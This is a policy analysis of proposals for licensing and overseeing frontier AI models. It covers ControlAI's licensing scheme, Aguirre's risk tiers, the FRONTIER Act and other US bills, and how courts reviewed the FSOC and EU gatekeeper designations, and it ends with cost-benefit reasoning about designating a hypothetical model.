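ControlAI proposes an independent regulator led by a bipartisan panel of commissioners, much like the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A developer would need a training license for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP and have to present a plan for reducing risks and shutting the system down. Cloud providers and data centers operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need a compute license, which would require them to track their hardware and verify their customers. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application license and have to declare the application's purposes and the sectors where people will use it.

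The facility threshold is low. One modern chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so roughly a hundred chips reach it. At 40 percent of capacity, those chips would take almost eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations. California's vetoed SB 1047 set its threshold for computing clusters a thousand times higher. A low threshold makes it harder to spread a large training run over many small facilities, and a hundred chips are more than enough to modify an existing model. But the license would also cover many university and company clusters that could not train a frontier model in a useful amount of time.

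Heron's training compute is 20 percent above the threshold, so its developer would need a license before training it. The regulator would have to decide from a plan, because Heron's ability to find flaws would not exist until it was trained. Training Heron in two months would require a data center to sustain about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the data center's owner would need a compute license too.

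After release, any of the few hundred business customers that builds a product on Heron would need an application license. Approval is automatic if an application is "substantially similar" to one that already has a license and involves no significant capability upgrade. Most customers would probably qualify, but a security firm that connected Heron to tools for scanning networks might not. Doubtful cases would depend on how similar two applications are, and ControlAI does not define similarity.

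China's registration procedure for applications that use an already filed model suggests that a government can process large numbers of them if the check is light. The ControlAI version would have to be equally light to be workable, so it would be unlikely to reveal much about a dangerous new use.

If the company had stopped at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would not have needed a training license, but the regulator could still have acted. ControlAI would prohibit certain capabilities even in models below the thresholds. Under its proposal, AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, must not escape its environment, and should not improve or develop other AI systems. The regulator could also forbid even authorized access to outside networks if it considered the extent of that access unsafe.

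This covers models that fall below a compute threshold but are more capable because of better algorithms. It also makes the thresholds much less informative, because a developer below them knows that it does not need to apply for a license but does not know whether its model is legal. Read literally, the ban on AI that improves AI could cover an ordinary coding assistant that helps an engineer fix a training program. Officials would have to decide which kinds of assistance count as prohibited self-improvement.

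Under ControlAI's outline, an AI Security Board of experts would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of dangerous models or applications. ControlAI does not describe any hearing, written reasons or appeal. If Congress added nothing, general administrative law would provide some of these, but a company facing a shutdown order needs to know how quickly it can get the order reviewed. It is also unclear from the outline whether the commissioners could overrule the board.

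### Aguirre's risk tiers

Aguirre's scheme places a model by counting how many of three properties it has to a strong degree:

- **Autonomy:** it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex real-world actions, without much human oversight.
- **Generality:** it performs a wide range of tasks, including some its developers did not train it for.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is a general model.

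| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that risks are bounded, and further specifications such as a kill switch |
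| RT-4 | Also above 10²⁷ FLOP for training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In the second and third tiers, national authorities must approve the safety case in every country where people can use the model, so a developer would have to satisfy several governments.

The scheme handles specialized models better than the EU's AI Act. Aguirre gives the protein model AlphaFold as an example of strong intelligence without generality, which would put it in RT-1. ESM3 would presumably be in RT-1 too, and nobody would have to argue that a protein model is "general-purpose".

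The scheme deals less well with a general model that has one exceptional skill. Because Heron is general, the scheme judges its intelligence across a broad range of tasks, and Heron is mediocre at most of them. It would count as strong only in generality and fall in RT-1. If it could also search for flaws by itself for hours, it would be strong in autonomy too and move to RT-2, where its developer needs an approved safety case. The tier depends on what counts as "strong", which the scheme explains with examples rather than a test.

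The third tier also has a timing problem, because a developer needs approval before training a model that will be strong in all three properties, when the developer can only predict how strong the model will be. A company that expects its model to fall just short could train it without approval and find out later that the prediction was wrong.

The compute cap is clearer, and its accounting is stricter than in the state laws. The total for a distilled model includes the computation used to train the larger model whose outputs it learned from, so distillation no longer brings a developer below a threshold. Discarded trial models do not count. But a developer who trains on another company's model would need that company's compute figures.

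In Aguirre's example of how to introduce the cap, the US government first halts training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and requires registration of those above 10²⁵. An international agency, which he compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency, later takes over. It could lower the cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety. No country has agreed to this, so no one yet has the authority to lift the prohibition.

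### Congress moves from licensing to testing

In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework that Smith describes as advocating a licensing regime for advanced AI models. The framework was a statement of principles rather than a bill.

The two senators' later bill, the Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, is narrower. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights when the Energy Secretary asks. A developer that had not complied would be barred from deploying its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

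A developer must participate in the program to deploy a system. The program produces a report on each system's risks, but the bill gives the Secretary no express power to reject a system that does badly. The bill also sets no deadline for testing and no limit on requests for information. A Secretary who wanted to delay a release could keep asking for more material, and the developer would be out of compliance until it answered. The bill mentions licensing only as something the Secretary may recommend to Congress in a plan due within 360 days.

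The Secretary may propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. The existing definition is unusually broad in that it does not require a system to be general. A weather model above 10²⁶ operations would have to take part, though it would fall outside the state laws' definition of a foundation model.

As of June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page for S. 2938 showed no action after the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

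In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It runs 269 pages and covers subjects from frontier AI to workforce development, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, a statutory basis. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

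The pair and four other members then introduced a more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, according to Lumenova AI's *U.S. Lawmakers Propose FRONTIER Act to Establish Federal Oversight of Frontier AI* (2026). This bill and the Senate bill will each lapse if not passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers and emergency orders

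The FRONTIER Act would let AI developers release models without a license, but would require "very large" developers to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer is "very large" if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, over the past three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

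The spending test is a step towards the company-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. But verification would apply only to developers that meet both financial tests, so a laboratory without sales would still be exempt, as it is from the heavier duties under the state laws.

Verifiers report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether safeguards meet that standard. Congress would leave this judgment partly to private verifiers and partly to the official who decides whether their methods deserve a license.

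Under the bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security can raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but cannot lower them. The official must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account improvements in algorithms. Those improvements are a reason to lower the compute threshold, so the official must consider evidence without having the power to act on it.

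If a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A verifier that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. An order can proceed in two stages:

1. A provisional order rests on a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. It can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show adequate evidence for it.
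2. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with new findings based on the facts at that time.

A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful. Congress would learn of every order within three days.

This is far more protection than Anthropic had in June 2026, but the new procedure might not have produced a court ruling either. Courts may not review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional claims. The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, well within the 45 days.

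The quality of the evidence would also depend on the Secretary. Before making final findings, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the Secretary has published. A Secretary who has published none has no such duty, and so has a reason not to publish. A simple remedy would be to require the Secretary to publish the methods by a fixed date.

The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit improvised orders, but a future Secretary might still avoid the procedure by relying on another ground, such as the military-intelligence provision cited in the Anthropic letter.

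Heron, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, is outside all of this, so the Secretary could not suspend it however alarming its test results were. The one exception is that an emergency order normally extends to models that anyone bound by it later trains, in substantial part, on the restricted model's outputs, so a distilled copy could be covered despite its size.

### Proposals from the AI companies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. OpenAI published its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on June 2, the day Trump signed the order on classified testing. The blueprint cites concerns about cyber offense, biological misuse and AI that speeds up its own development.

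The proposals differ on who can stop a release. In a critical markup of OpenAI's plan, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, contrasts it with a plan by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei would let the government block or reverse a deployment, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block one. Amodei's plan is much closer to licensing, judged by whether a developer must wait for an official decision.

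The power to reverse a deployment matters when officials learn about a danger only after release, as they did with Fable 5. Amodei supports this power even though his own company suffered from such a reversal. Any version of the agency he proposes would have to provide the statutory process that Anthropic found missing in June.

The institute's main criticism of OpenAI's plan is that it relies on things that do not exist yet, including evaluation methods, measures of self-improvement and loss of control, and certified assessors. If Congress overrode state AI laws before building the federal system, there might be neither state nor federal regulation in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem. Its limits on state laws have no delayed start, but large developers would get at least a year to publish their safety frameworks, and verification would begin no sooner than a year after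 the first verifier is licensed.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would define frontier models by their benchmark results and might later make its tests compulsory. Such a definition could include Heron if the body chose a benchmark for finding software flaws and did not average Heron's score with weaker scores on other benchmarks. The body would decide who is covered by choosing the benchmarks and qualifying scores, and it could change both without new legislation.

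The flexibility to change benchmarks is valuable because they age quickly. The draft statute that used a score of 1300 on the SAT shows the risk of legislators fixing a benchmark themselves. But the engineers who understand the tests best mostly work for the companies whose systems would be tested. If tests became a condition of release, a standards body dominated by large laboratories would in effect be licensing its members' competitors.

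### Capture and concentrated power

Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, is a particular danger here because few people outside those companies understand frontier models. Smith notes that machine-learning expertise is scarce in the federal government. He supports licensing but warns that sprawling requirements could lock in the dominance of a few powerful firms. A now-defunct Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, provided that new requirements should not keep new companies out.

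CAIP's 2024 bill includes personnel rules meant to prevent regulatory capture. Senior officials could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving office. These rules would stop an engineer from approving a former employer's model, but they would also exclude many of the people best able to judge such models. Mowshowitz worries that the rules may be too strict.

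ControlAI suggests funding the regulator through fees from the companies it oversees, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does. The FDA collects fees from a whole industry, while a frontier AI regulator might depend on five or six companies. Setting fees in advance, regardless of approvals, would reduce the pressure to favor those companies, but losing even one of them would still leave the regulator short of money.

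Under the FRONTIER Act, developers choose and pay their own verifiers, so a lenient verifier may attract more business. To counter this, the bill sets rules on verifiers' independence and requires a yearly government report on the verification market. A verifier also loses its license if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. This is a substantial deterrent, but the penalty applies only after someone discovers the failure.

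A narrow trigger limits how much regulatory capture can harm small firms, since an agency cannot refuse a license to a company that does not need one. The $1 billion exemption in CAIP's second bill therefore probably protects newcomers better than any rule about officials' shareholdings. However, the exemption would not protect the next serious competitor to the largest laboratories, because that company would cross the threshold just as it became a threat to them.

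The opposite fear is that the government will gain too much power over companies. CAIP's 2024 bill would let the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year without Congress. During that time, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights or halt frontier development. A president could use these powers against a company for political reasons, and the company would have little time to recover from a moratorium.

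Mowshowitz dislikes emergency powers but thinks a president facing an imminent danger would act anyway, so he argues that Congress should define the power beforehand. The events of June 2026 partly support his view, since the Commerce Department used an export provision when no AI statute was available. Those events give less support to the breadth of CAIP's version, because a year is a long time for an order that may rest on one mistaken report. CAIP's 2025 bill keeps emergency powers but adds compensation for innocent parties, which would give officials a financial reason to check the evidence before they act.

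## How courts have reviewed designations of financial firms and digital platforms

Several proposed AI laws would let a developer challenge a designation in court, but no court has yet ruled on an AI model's designation. Courts have reviewed similar decisions in finance and digital markets. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council can place a financial company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision. In the EU, the Commission can designate a large technology company as a "gatekeeper" for a particular service under the Digital Markets Act. A designated company can keep operating without permission, unlike a company that needs a license, but both designations impose expensive duties, and companies have sued over them.

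### How the council chose MetLife

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in 2010, after investment banks and other lightly supervised firms had helped spread the 2008 financial crisis. Weber (2019), in *The FSOC's Designation Program as a Case Study*, describes its role as filling gaps between the existing regulators. Under section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the council's voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it.

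The council can designate a company if "material financial distress" at the company, or the company's size, activities or connections, could threaten the country's financial stability. The law lists ten factors to consider, such as how much the company has borrowed, its dealings with other large financial firms, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely another agency already regulates it. The council may add any other "risk-related" factor it considers appropriate, and the law does not assign weights to any of the factors.

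In guidance issued in 2012, the council described three stages:

1. It applied the same numerical thresholds, for size and borrowing among other things, to a broad group of companies.
2. Its staff studied the companies that remained, mainly using public information and data from other regulators. The companies did not know about this.
3. It notified a company that it was under consideration. The company could then submit evidence and request a hearing.

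Like the compute filter that Heim and Koessler propose for AI, the first stage only selected candidates for closer study.

According to Hughes Hubbard's *Risk is in the eye of the beholder*, the council designated four firms: AIG, Prudential, General Electric's finance arm and MetLife. MetLife, the largest US life insurer, learned in July 2013 that it had reached the third stage. It met the council's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. In December 2014, after a hearing, the council voted 9 to 1 to designate MetLife and gave it an explanation of about 300 pages.

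The council relied on the first ground, distress. It argued that a failing MetLife could harm the economy in two ways. Firms that had lent to MetLife or invested in it would lose money, and MetLife might have to sell assets quickly, which would push down their prices and hurt other holders.

### Why the judge rescinded the designation

MetLife sued, and on March 30, 2016, Rosemary Collyer, a federal judge in Washington, rescinded the designation. Dodd-Frank lets a court review only whether a designation was "arbitrary and capricious". Collyer (2016) explains in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* that a judge must uphold a decision that has a rational basis, even if she would have decided differently. She found that the council had failed this lenient test because it had departed from its own guidance and refused to consider costs.

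The guidance grouped the ten statutory factors into six categories. Three, including size and connections to other firms, were meant to show how much damage a company's failure could do. The other three, including borrowing and existing regulation, were meant to show how vulnerable the company was to failure. For MetLife, the council used all six to assess damage. It assumed that the company was already in distress and never examined how likely that was. An agency may change its approach if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons, but the council insisted that it had changed nothing.

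The council had also promised to find a threat only where the harm would be severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". Its analysis of MetLife mostly added up what other firms had at stake, and Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". For example, the council noted that investors held $30.6 billion of one type of security and "could sustain losses". It refused to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, the assets that creditors can take if a borrower doesn't pay, because a rush to sell collateral could depress prices. That concern is reasonable, but the council did not estimate the effect on prices either.

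On costs, Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, which the Supreme Court had decided the previous year. The Environmental Protection Agency had decided, without considering cost, that it was "appropriate and necessary" to regulate power plants. It put the cost at $9.6 billion a year. The Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not call regulation appropriate while ignoring cost. Collyer noted that Dodd-Frank's catch-all factor also uses the word "appropriate". That factor must be "risk-related" too, and MetLife had argued that cost met this test because billions of dollars in new costs could make the company more likely to fail. The council had never responded to that argument.

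The council could not have calculated those costs exactly, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards that designated insurers would have to meet. Collyer replied that the council had called cost irrelevant rather than postponing the question.

The ruling on costs is the more debatable part of the judgment, because the court derived a duty to weigh costs from a clause about risk. The ruling on the guidance is harder to fault, although it leaves open whether the guidance was right. According to Weber, the council gave in to industry requests for an extra criterion and then declined to apply it. He says the criterion narrows the range of firms the council can designate, arguably contrary to the statute. His description fits the vulnerability test. If he is right, the council lost because it did not apply a criterion that it should not have adopted.

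The government appealed. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Brief for Appellant* (2016) argued that the guidance had never committed the council to assess the likelihood of distress, and that the statute allows for the inherent uncertainty of financial crises. The *Academic Experts in Financial Regulation Amicus Brief* (2016) replied that the council had to consider likelihood. The appeals court never settled the question, because the government dropped the appeal in January 2018, after a change of administration.

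### An empty list and changing guidance

The other three firms left the list without a court ruling. The council released General Electric's finance arm in 2016, after it had sold much of its business. It released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. According to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, the council has not designated any firm in more than a decade.

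During that time it rewrote its guidance twice, and in March 2026 it published a third revision for comment in the Federal Register (2026):

| | Starting point | Likelihood of distress | Costs and benefits | What counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Individual companies | Vulnerability test, not applied to MetLife | Not weighed | "Significant damage" to the economy |
| 2019 | Risky activities across the industry | Assessed | Weighed | "Severe damage" to the economy |
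| 2023 | No priority for activities | Not assessed | Not weighed | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy |
| 2026 proposal | Risky activities across the industry | Assessed | Weighed | "Severe damage" to the economy |

The two grounds for designation in Section 113 have stayed the same, but the guidance on applying them has changed with the administration. A company with the same accounts could be a serious candidate for designation under the 2023 guidance and practically safe under the 2019 version. The 2026 proposal would also have the council tell a company, before designating it, what it could do to remove the threat.

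The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the council's July 15 meeting reports that members discussed the public comments on the proposal and would keep working on the text. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), which covers the next meeting on September 29, mentions votes on the budget and the minutes but none on the guidance. The 2023 guidance applies until the council adopts a new version.

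### Numerical presumptions for online platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act gives officials less discretion at the start. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and hold an entrenched and durable position. The law presumes that a company meets all three conditions if its service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. The company must also have either a market value of at least €75 billion or annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion.

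A company above the thresholds can argue that, exceptionally, it does not meet the underlying conditions. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small* explains that the Commission may reject these arguments without a full investigation if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption that the company meets the conditions. If they meet that standard, the Commission may open a full investigation.

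Companies have used this procedure successfully. In September 2023 the Commission accepted the arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser without an investigation. It investigated Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service, and in February 2024 decided not to designate any of them. Bing had enough users to pass the threshold, but Microsoft argued that it was tiny compared with Google Search.

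The Commission can also investigate and designate a service that falls below the thresholds. In April 2024, after an investigation of almost eight months, it designated iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, which had too few end users to meet the threshold. However, iPadOS had eleven times the threshold number of business users, and the Commission expected the number of end users to rise. It also found that both groups were locked in.

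The iPadOS decision is the closest precedent for designating an AI model below the AI Act's compute threshold, such as the protein model ESM3. The decision is encouraging for the Commission, but iPadOS was an easier case because it narrowly missed one threshold and far exceeded another. ESM3 is far below the compute threshold and has no public user figures.

### How strong a rebuttal must be

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was the first company to get a judgment on a gatekeeper designation. It did not dispute that it met the thresholds. It met the financial threshold because of its market value, but argued that this value came mainly from its business in China and that its low EU turnover showed it had little impact on the EU market. It also argued that TikTok was not an important gateway, partly because it lacked an ecosystem of connected services.

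On 17 July 2024 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, upheld the Commission's designation of ByteDance as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). According to Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's little piece of heaven*, a company must show with "a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption of gatekeeper status is in doubt. Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling* reports that the court found the Commission had made a legal error by treating low EU turnover as irrelevant. The error did not change the result, because the Commission had relied on other evidence that ByteDance had not adequately countered, such as TikTok's growth in the EU.

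ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. At the hearing in May 2026, it argued that it only had to "call into question" its status, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). On 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, an independent adviser to the court, recommended dismissing the appeal and endorsed the "high degree of plausibility" standard. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, places this standard between the mere doubts that ByteDance thought sufficient and the near-certainty that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" seem to require.

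The opinion does not bind the judges and covers only some of ByteDance's arguments. The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reports that the court follows such opinions in about four out of five cases and that a ruling was expected within months.

If the Court of Justice agrees with Biondi, the Commission will probably cite the judgment when it rejects arguments under the AI Act, although the word "manifestly" appears in the Commission's guidelines but not in the Act's rebuttal provision. The thresholds in the two laws are also evidence of different things. A service with 45 million users and 10,000 business customers is likely, almost by definition, to be a gateway between them. Computation is much more indirect evidence of risk, so a presumption based on it should be easier to rebut.

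### The Meta and Apple judgments

Two more judgments followed in the summer of 2026:

| Service | Date of judgment | Result | Time since designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 17 July 2024 | Upheld, appeal pending | 10 months |
| Meta's Messenger | 3 June 2026 | Upheld | 33 months |
| Meta's Marketplace | 3 June 2026 | Annulled | 33 months |
| Apple's App Store and iOS | 8 July 2026 | Upheld | 34 months |

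The General Court annulled the designation of Marketplace, Meta's classified ads service, because the Commission had not adequately explained its reasoning. The ruling had little practical effect because, RTÉ reports, the Commission had already dropped the designation in 2025, when Marketplace fell below the user threshold.

Apple disputed whether its separate app stores for the iPhone, the iPad and its other devices count as one service. Each store has fewer users when counted alone. According to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026), the court treated them as a single service because they share the purpose of connecting app developers with users.

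AI regulators will face the same question with models that come in several versions. A test of common purpose would group all three sizes of ESM3 together. That makes sense for counting users but is a poor way to assess danger, because the versions differ in capability and in who can access them.

Apple also challenged the Commission's classification of iMessage. SCL's *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA* (2026) explains that the Commission had found iMessage to be the kind of service the law covers but had not designated it. The court declared these challenges inadmissible. A company that escapes designation may therefore be unable to contest findings the Commission made in reaching that decision. An AI provider could be in the same position if the Commission found that its specialized model was "general-purpose" but did not pose systemic risk.

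### How closely judges examine technical decisions

US courts separate what a law means from how an agency applies it. When Collyer ruled on MetLife, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under the doctrine from the 1984 *Chevron* case. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so federal judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still review an agency's findings of fact and its predictions under the lenient arbitrary-and-capricious test. Congress can also give an agency discretion, often with a word such as "appropriate", and a court then checks whether the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned properly.

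A court today would therefore defer less to the council's definition of a "threat to the financial stability of the United States", especially because the council has changed that definition so often. It would defer about as much as before to a council forecast of how losses would spread from MetLife. Under a federal AI law such as the FRONTIER Act, a judge would likewise decide independently what counts as developing a frontier model, but would be much more reluctant to overrule the Commerce Secretary's view that a particular model is about to cause a catastrophe. Congress can also remove most of this review, as it has for export controls.

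EU judges also interpret the law for themselves. When the Commission has made a complex economic or technical assessment, they ask whether it made a "manifest error". This test is stricter than it sounds because, since the 2005 merger case *Commission v Tetra Laval*, the courts have also checked that the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and that it can support the conclusion.

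Both regulators lost because they had not justified their decisions properly. Collyer did not find that MetLife was safe, and the General Court did not have to find that Marketplace was unimportant. Generalist judges can review a regulator's reasoning without being experts on insurance or online advertising, and they could do the same for AI. They could notice, for example, that the Commission had used test results from one version of a model to designate another, or had ignored a developer's evidence that older models could do the same thing. They would be much less able to tell whether the tests themselves were any good.

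### Applying this record to AI

Financial regulators have far better evidence than AI regulators. Insurers publish audited accounts, and the near-collapse of AIG in 2008 showed how one firm's losses can reach others. Even with that evidence, the council did not estimate how much damage MetLife's failure would cause. An AI agency estimating the damage from Heron, the hypothetical model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, would have to predict who would misuse the model, which systems they would attack and how quickly the owners would repair them. Like MetLife's collateral, those repairs would reduce the loss but might not eliminate it.

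A legislature can reduce how much the agency must prove by wording the law carefully. Collyer observed that the council's focus on MetLife's connections would have suited the second ground for designation, under which a company's size or interconnectedness can be enough. The council had instead chosen the distress ground, which required it to show how the company's failure would cause the damage. Similarly, if a law required a license for any model able to find serious software flaws unaided, the agency would have to prove only that ability. Requiring a license for models that "could threaten national security" would invite a dispute over every step from the model to the harm. The narrower wording is easier to defend in court, but it covers harmless models with the same ability and misses dangers the legislature did not list.

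Published criteria also gave MetLife a standard it could hold the council to. MetLife won mainly because the council did not follow the decision process it had published in 2012. An agency's lawyers might conclude that it should promise less, and the National Security Agency has promised nothing in public about its classified test for AI models. If Congress wants courts to review AI designations effectively, it should require the agency to publish its criteria.

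Court review is also slow compared with AI development. The council took 17 months to designate MetLife after notifying it, and the judge took another 15 to reverse the decision. MetLife was still selling much the same insurance at the end, but an AI model can be obsolete in less time. The General Court expedited the ByteDance case, yet even the 10 months it took would be too long for a developer waiting to release a model. A licensing law with a right of appeal would need to set a short deadline for the court's ruling or let a judge suspend the designation during the appeal.

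Courts seldom review an agency's failure to designate a firm. Weber points out that regulated companies have standing to challenge a criterion that keeps firms off the list but no incentive to do so, while the members of the public whom regulation protects struggle to establish standing. Nobody has won a judgment ordering the council to designate a firm, though it has gone more than a decade without designating one. The same imbalance would make AI regulators more cautious about including a model than about leaving one out. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill offers a partial remedy by giving a second official standing to sue an agency head who is too lax.

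The remedies available to a court also matter more for AI than they did for MetLife. Dodd-Frank lets a judge either dismiss the company's lawsuit or rescind the designation, so the court released MetLife completely over a flaw that the council could have corrected with a better explanation. The council could still have restarted the process with MetLife. If a court rescinded a license requirement for an AI model on similar grounds, the developer could publish the weights the next day, and a corrected decision would come too late. A licensing law could let the judge return a badly reasoned decision to the agency and keep the restriction in place for a fixed number of weeks while officials try to justify it.

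## Deciding when the risk is poorly understood

An official may have to decide whether to designate Heron, the hypothetical model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, a systemic risk when tests have not shown whether it could cause a disaster. Asking for more evidence is also a decision, because the developer may release the model in the meantime.

### Weighing harm against cost

A simple rule from cost-benefit analysis is to designate a model when

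p × H × s > C

where p is the probability that the model will cause grave harm if nobody intervenes, H the size of that harm in money, s the share of it that designation would prevent, and C the cost of designation. The cost includes paperwork, delay and whatever users lose while they wait.

Suppose the harm would be $100 billion, and designation would prevent half of it at a cost of $50 million. The break-even probability is

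$50 million ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion) = 0.001, or 0.1%

On these figures, an official who puts the chance of disaster above 1 in 1,000 should designate Heron, even if they think disaster is very unlikely. At a chance of 2 in 1,000, for example, designation saves an expected $100 million, twice what it costs.

The share of harm that designation would prevent matters as much as the probability. If attackers could get the same help from other models, or had already downloaded Heron's weights, designation might prevent only 1% of the harm, and the break-even probability would rise to 5%. A license requirement that can stop a release will usually prevent more harm than a reporting duty, but it also costs more, so the rule can justify one but not the other for the same model.

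The probability should cover only the risk that the model adds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends measuring this increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The paper also points out that nobody has settled what to compare a new model with. If the comparison includes models that competitors are expected to release, every developer can argue that its own model adds little risk, and all of them can then behave recklessly.

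### When experts disagree a thousandfold

Suppose one adviser puts the probability of disaster at 1% and another at 0.001%. If the harm and the share of it prevented are the same as in the example, designation saves an expected $500 million on the first estimate and $500,000 on the second. Designation costs $50 million, so the expected savings exceed the cost only on the first estimate.

If the official averaged the two estimates, the choice of averaging method would decide whether Heron needs a license. The ordinary average is about 0.5%, which favors designation. The geometric average, a common choice for numbers of very different sizes, is about 0.03%, which does not favor it.

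More discussion may not resolve the advisers' disagreement either. Hacker and colleagues describe what Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario call a convergence problem, in which computer scientists, engineers and lawyers can each model systemic risk legitimately and reach incompatible results. Regulators have no principled way to reconcile those results.

Koessler and colleagues explain that the estimates are poor partly because AI has caused few serious incidents from which to calculate a rate, so analysts depend on models and expert judgment. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do and how customers use them, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and weak points in society. The researchers therefore recommend that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. For now, they would use the estimates mainly to help set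 capability thresholds, which testers can check more reliably.

Even with good estimates, regulators would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Regulators in established industries have much better data than AI regulators do, but they accept very different levels of risk. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the yearly probability they accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference.

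The cost rule is still useful when advisers disagree about the risk. If all their estimates are above 0.1%, the official can designate Heron without finding out who is right. If some are above and some below, the official can use the rule to work out how far new evidence would have to move the estimates to change the decision.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Koessler and colleagues think it prudent to leave a larger margin of safety when the possible harm is more serious and harder to reverse. Dutch nuclear regulation similarly sets disproportionately strict limits for larger accidents. The maximum yearly probability is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. The limit is therefore 10,000 times as strict for an accident that is 100 times as deadly.

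An AI regulator could apply the same idea by designating Heron at a probability well below 0.1%. But no formula gives the right margin, and with a large enough margin, almost any capable model would qualify.

Waiting for evidence also has value, because a test that finishes in six weeks might show that designation is unnecessary. Waiting is sensible as long as the official can still act afterwards. If people use the model over the internet, the official mostly can, because the developer can withdraw it, although an attacker may have used it by then. But a developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so waiting isn't sensible when publication is imminent.

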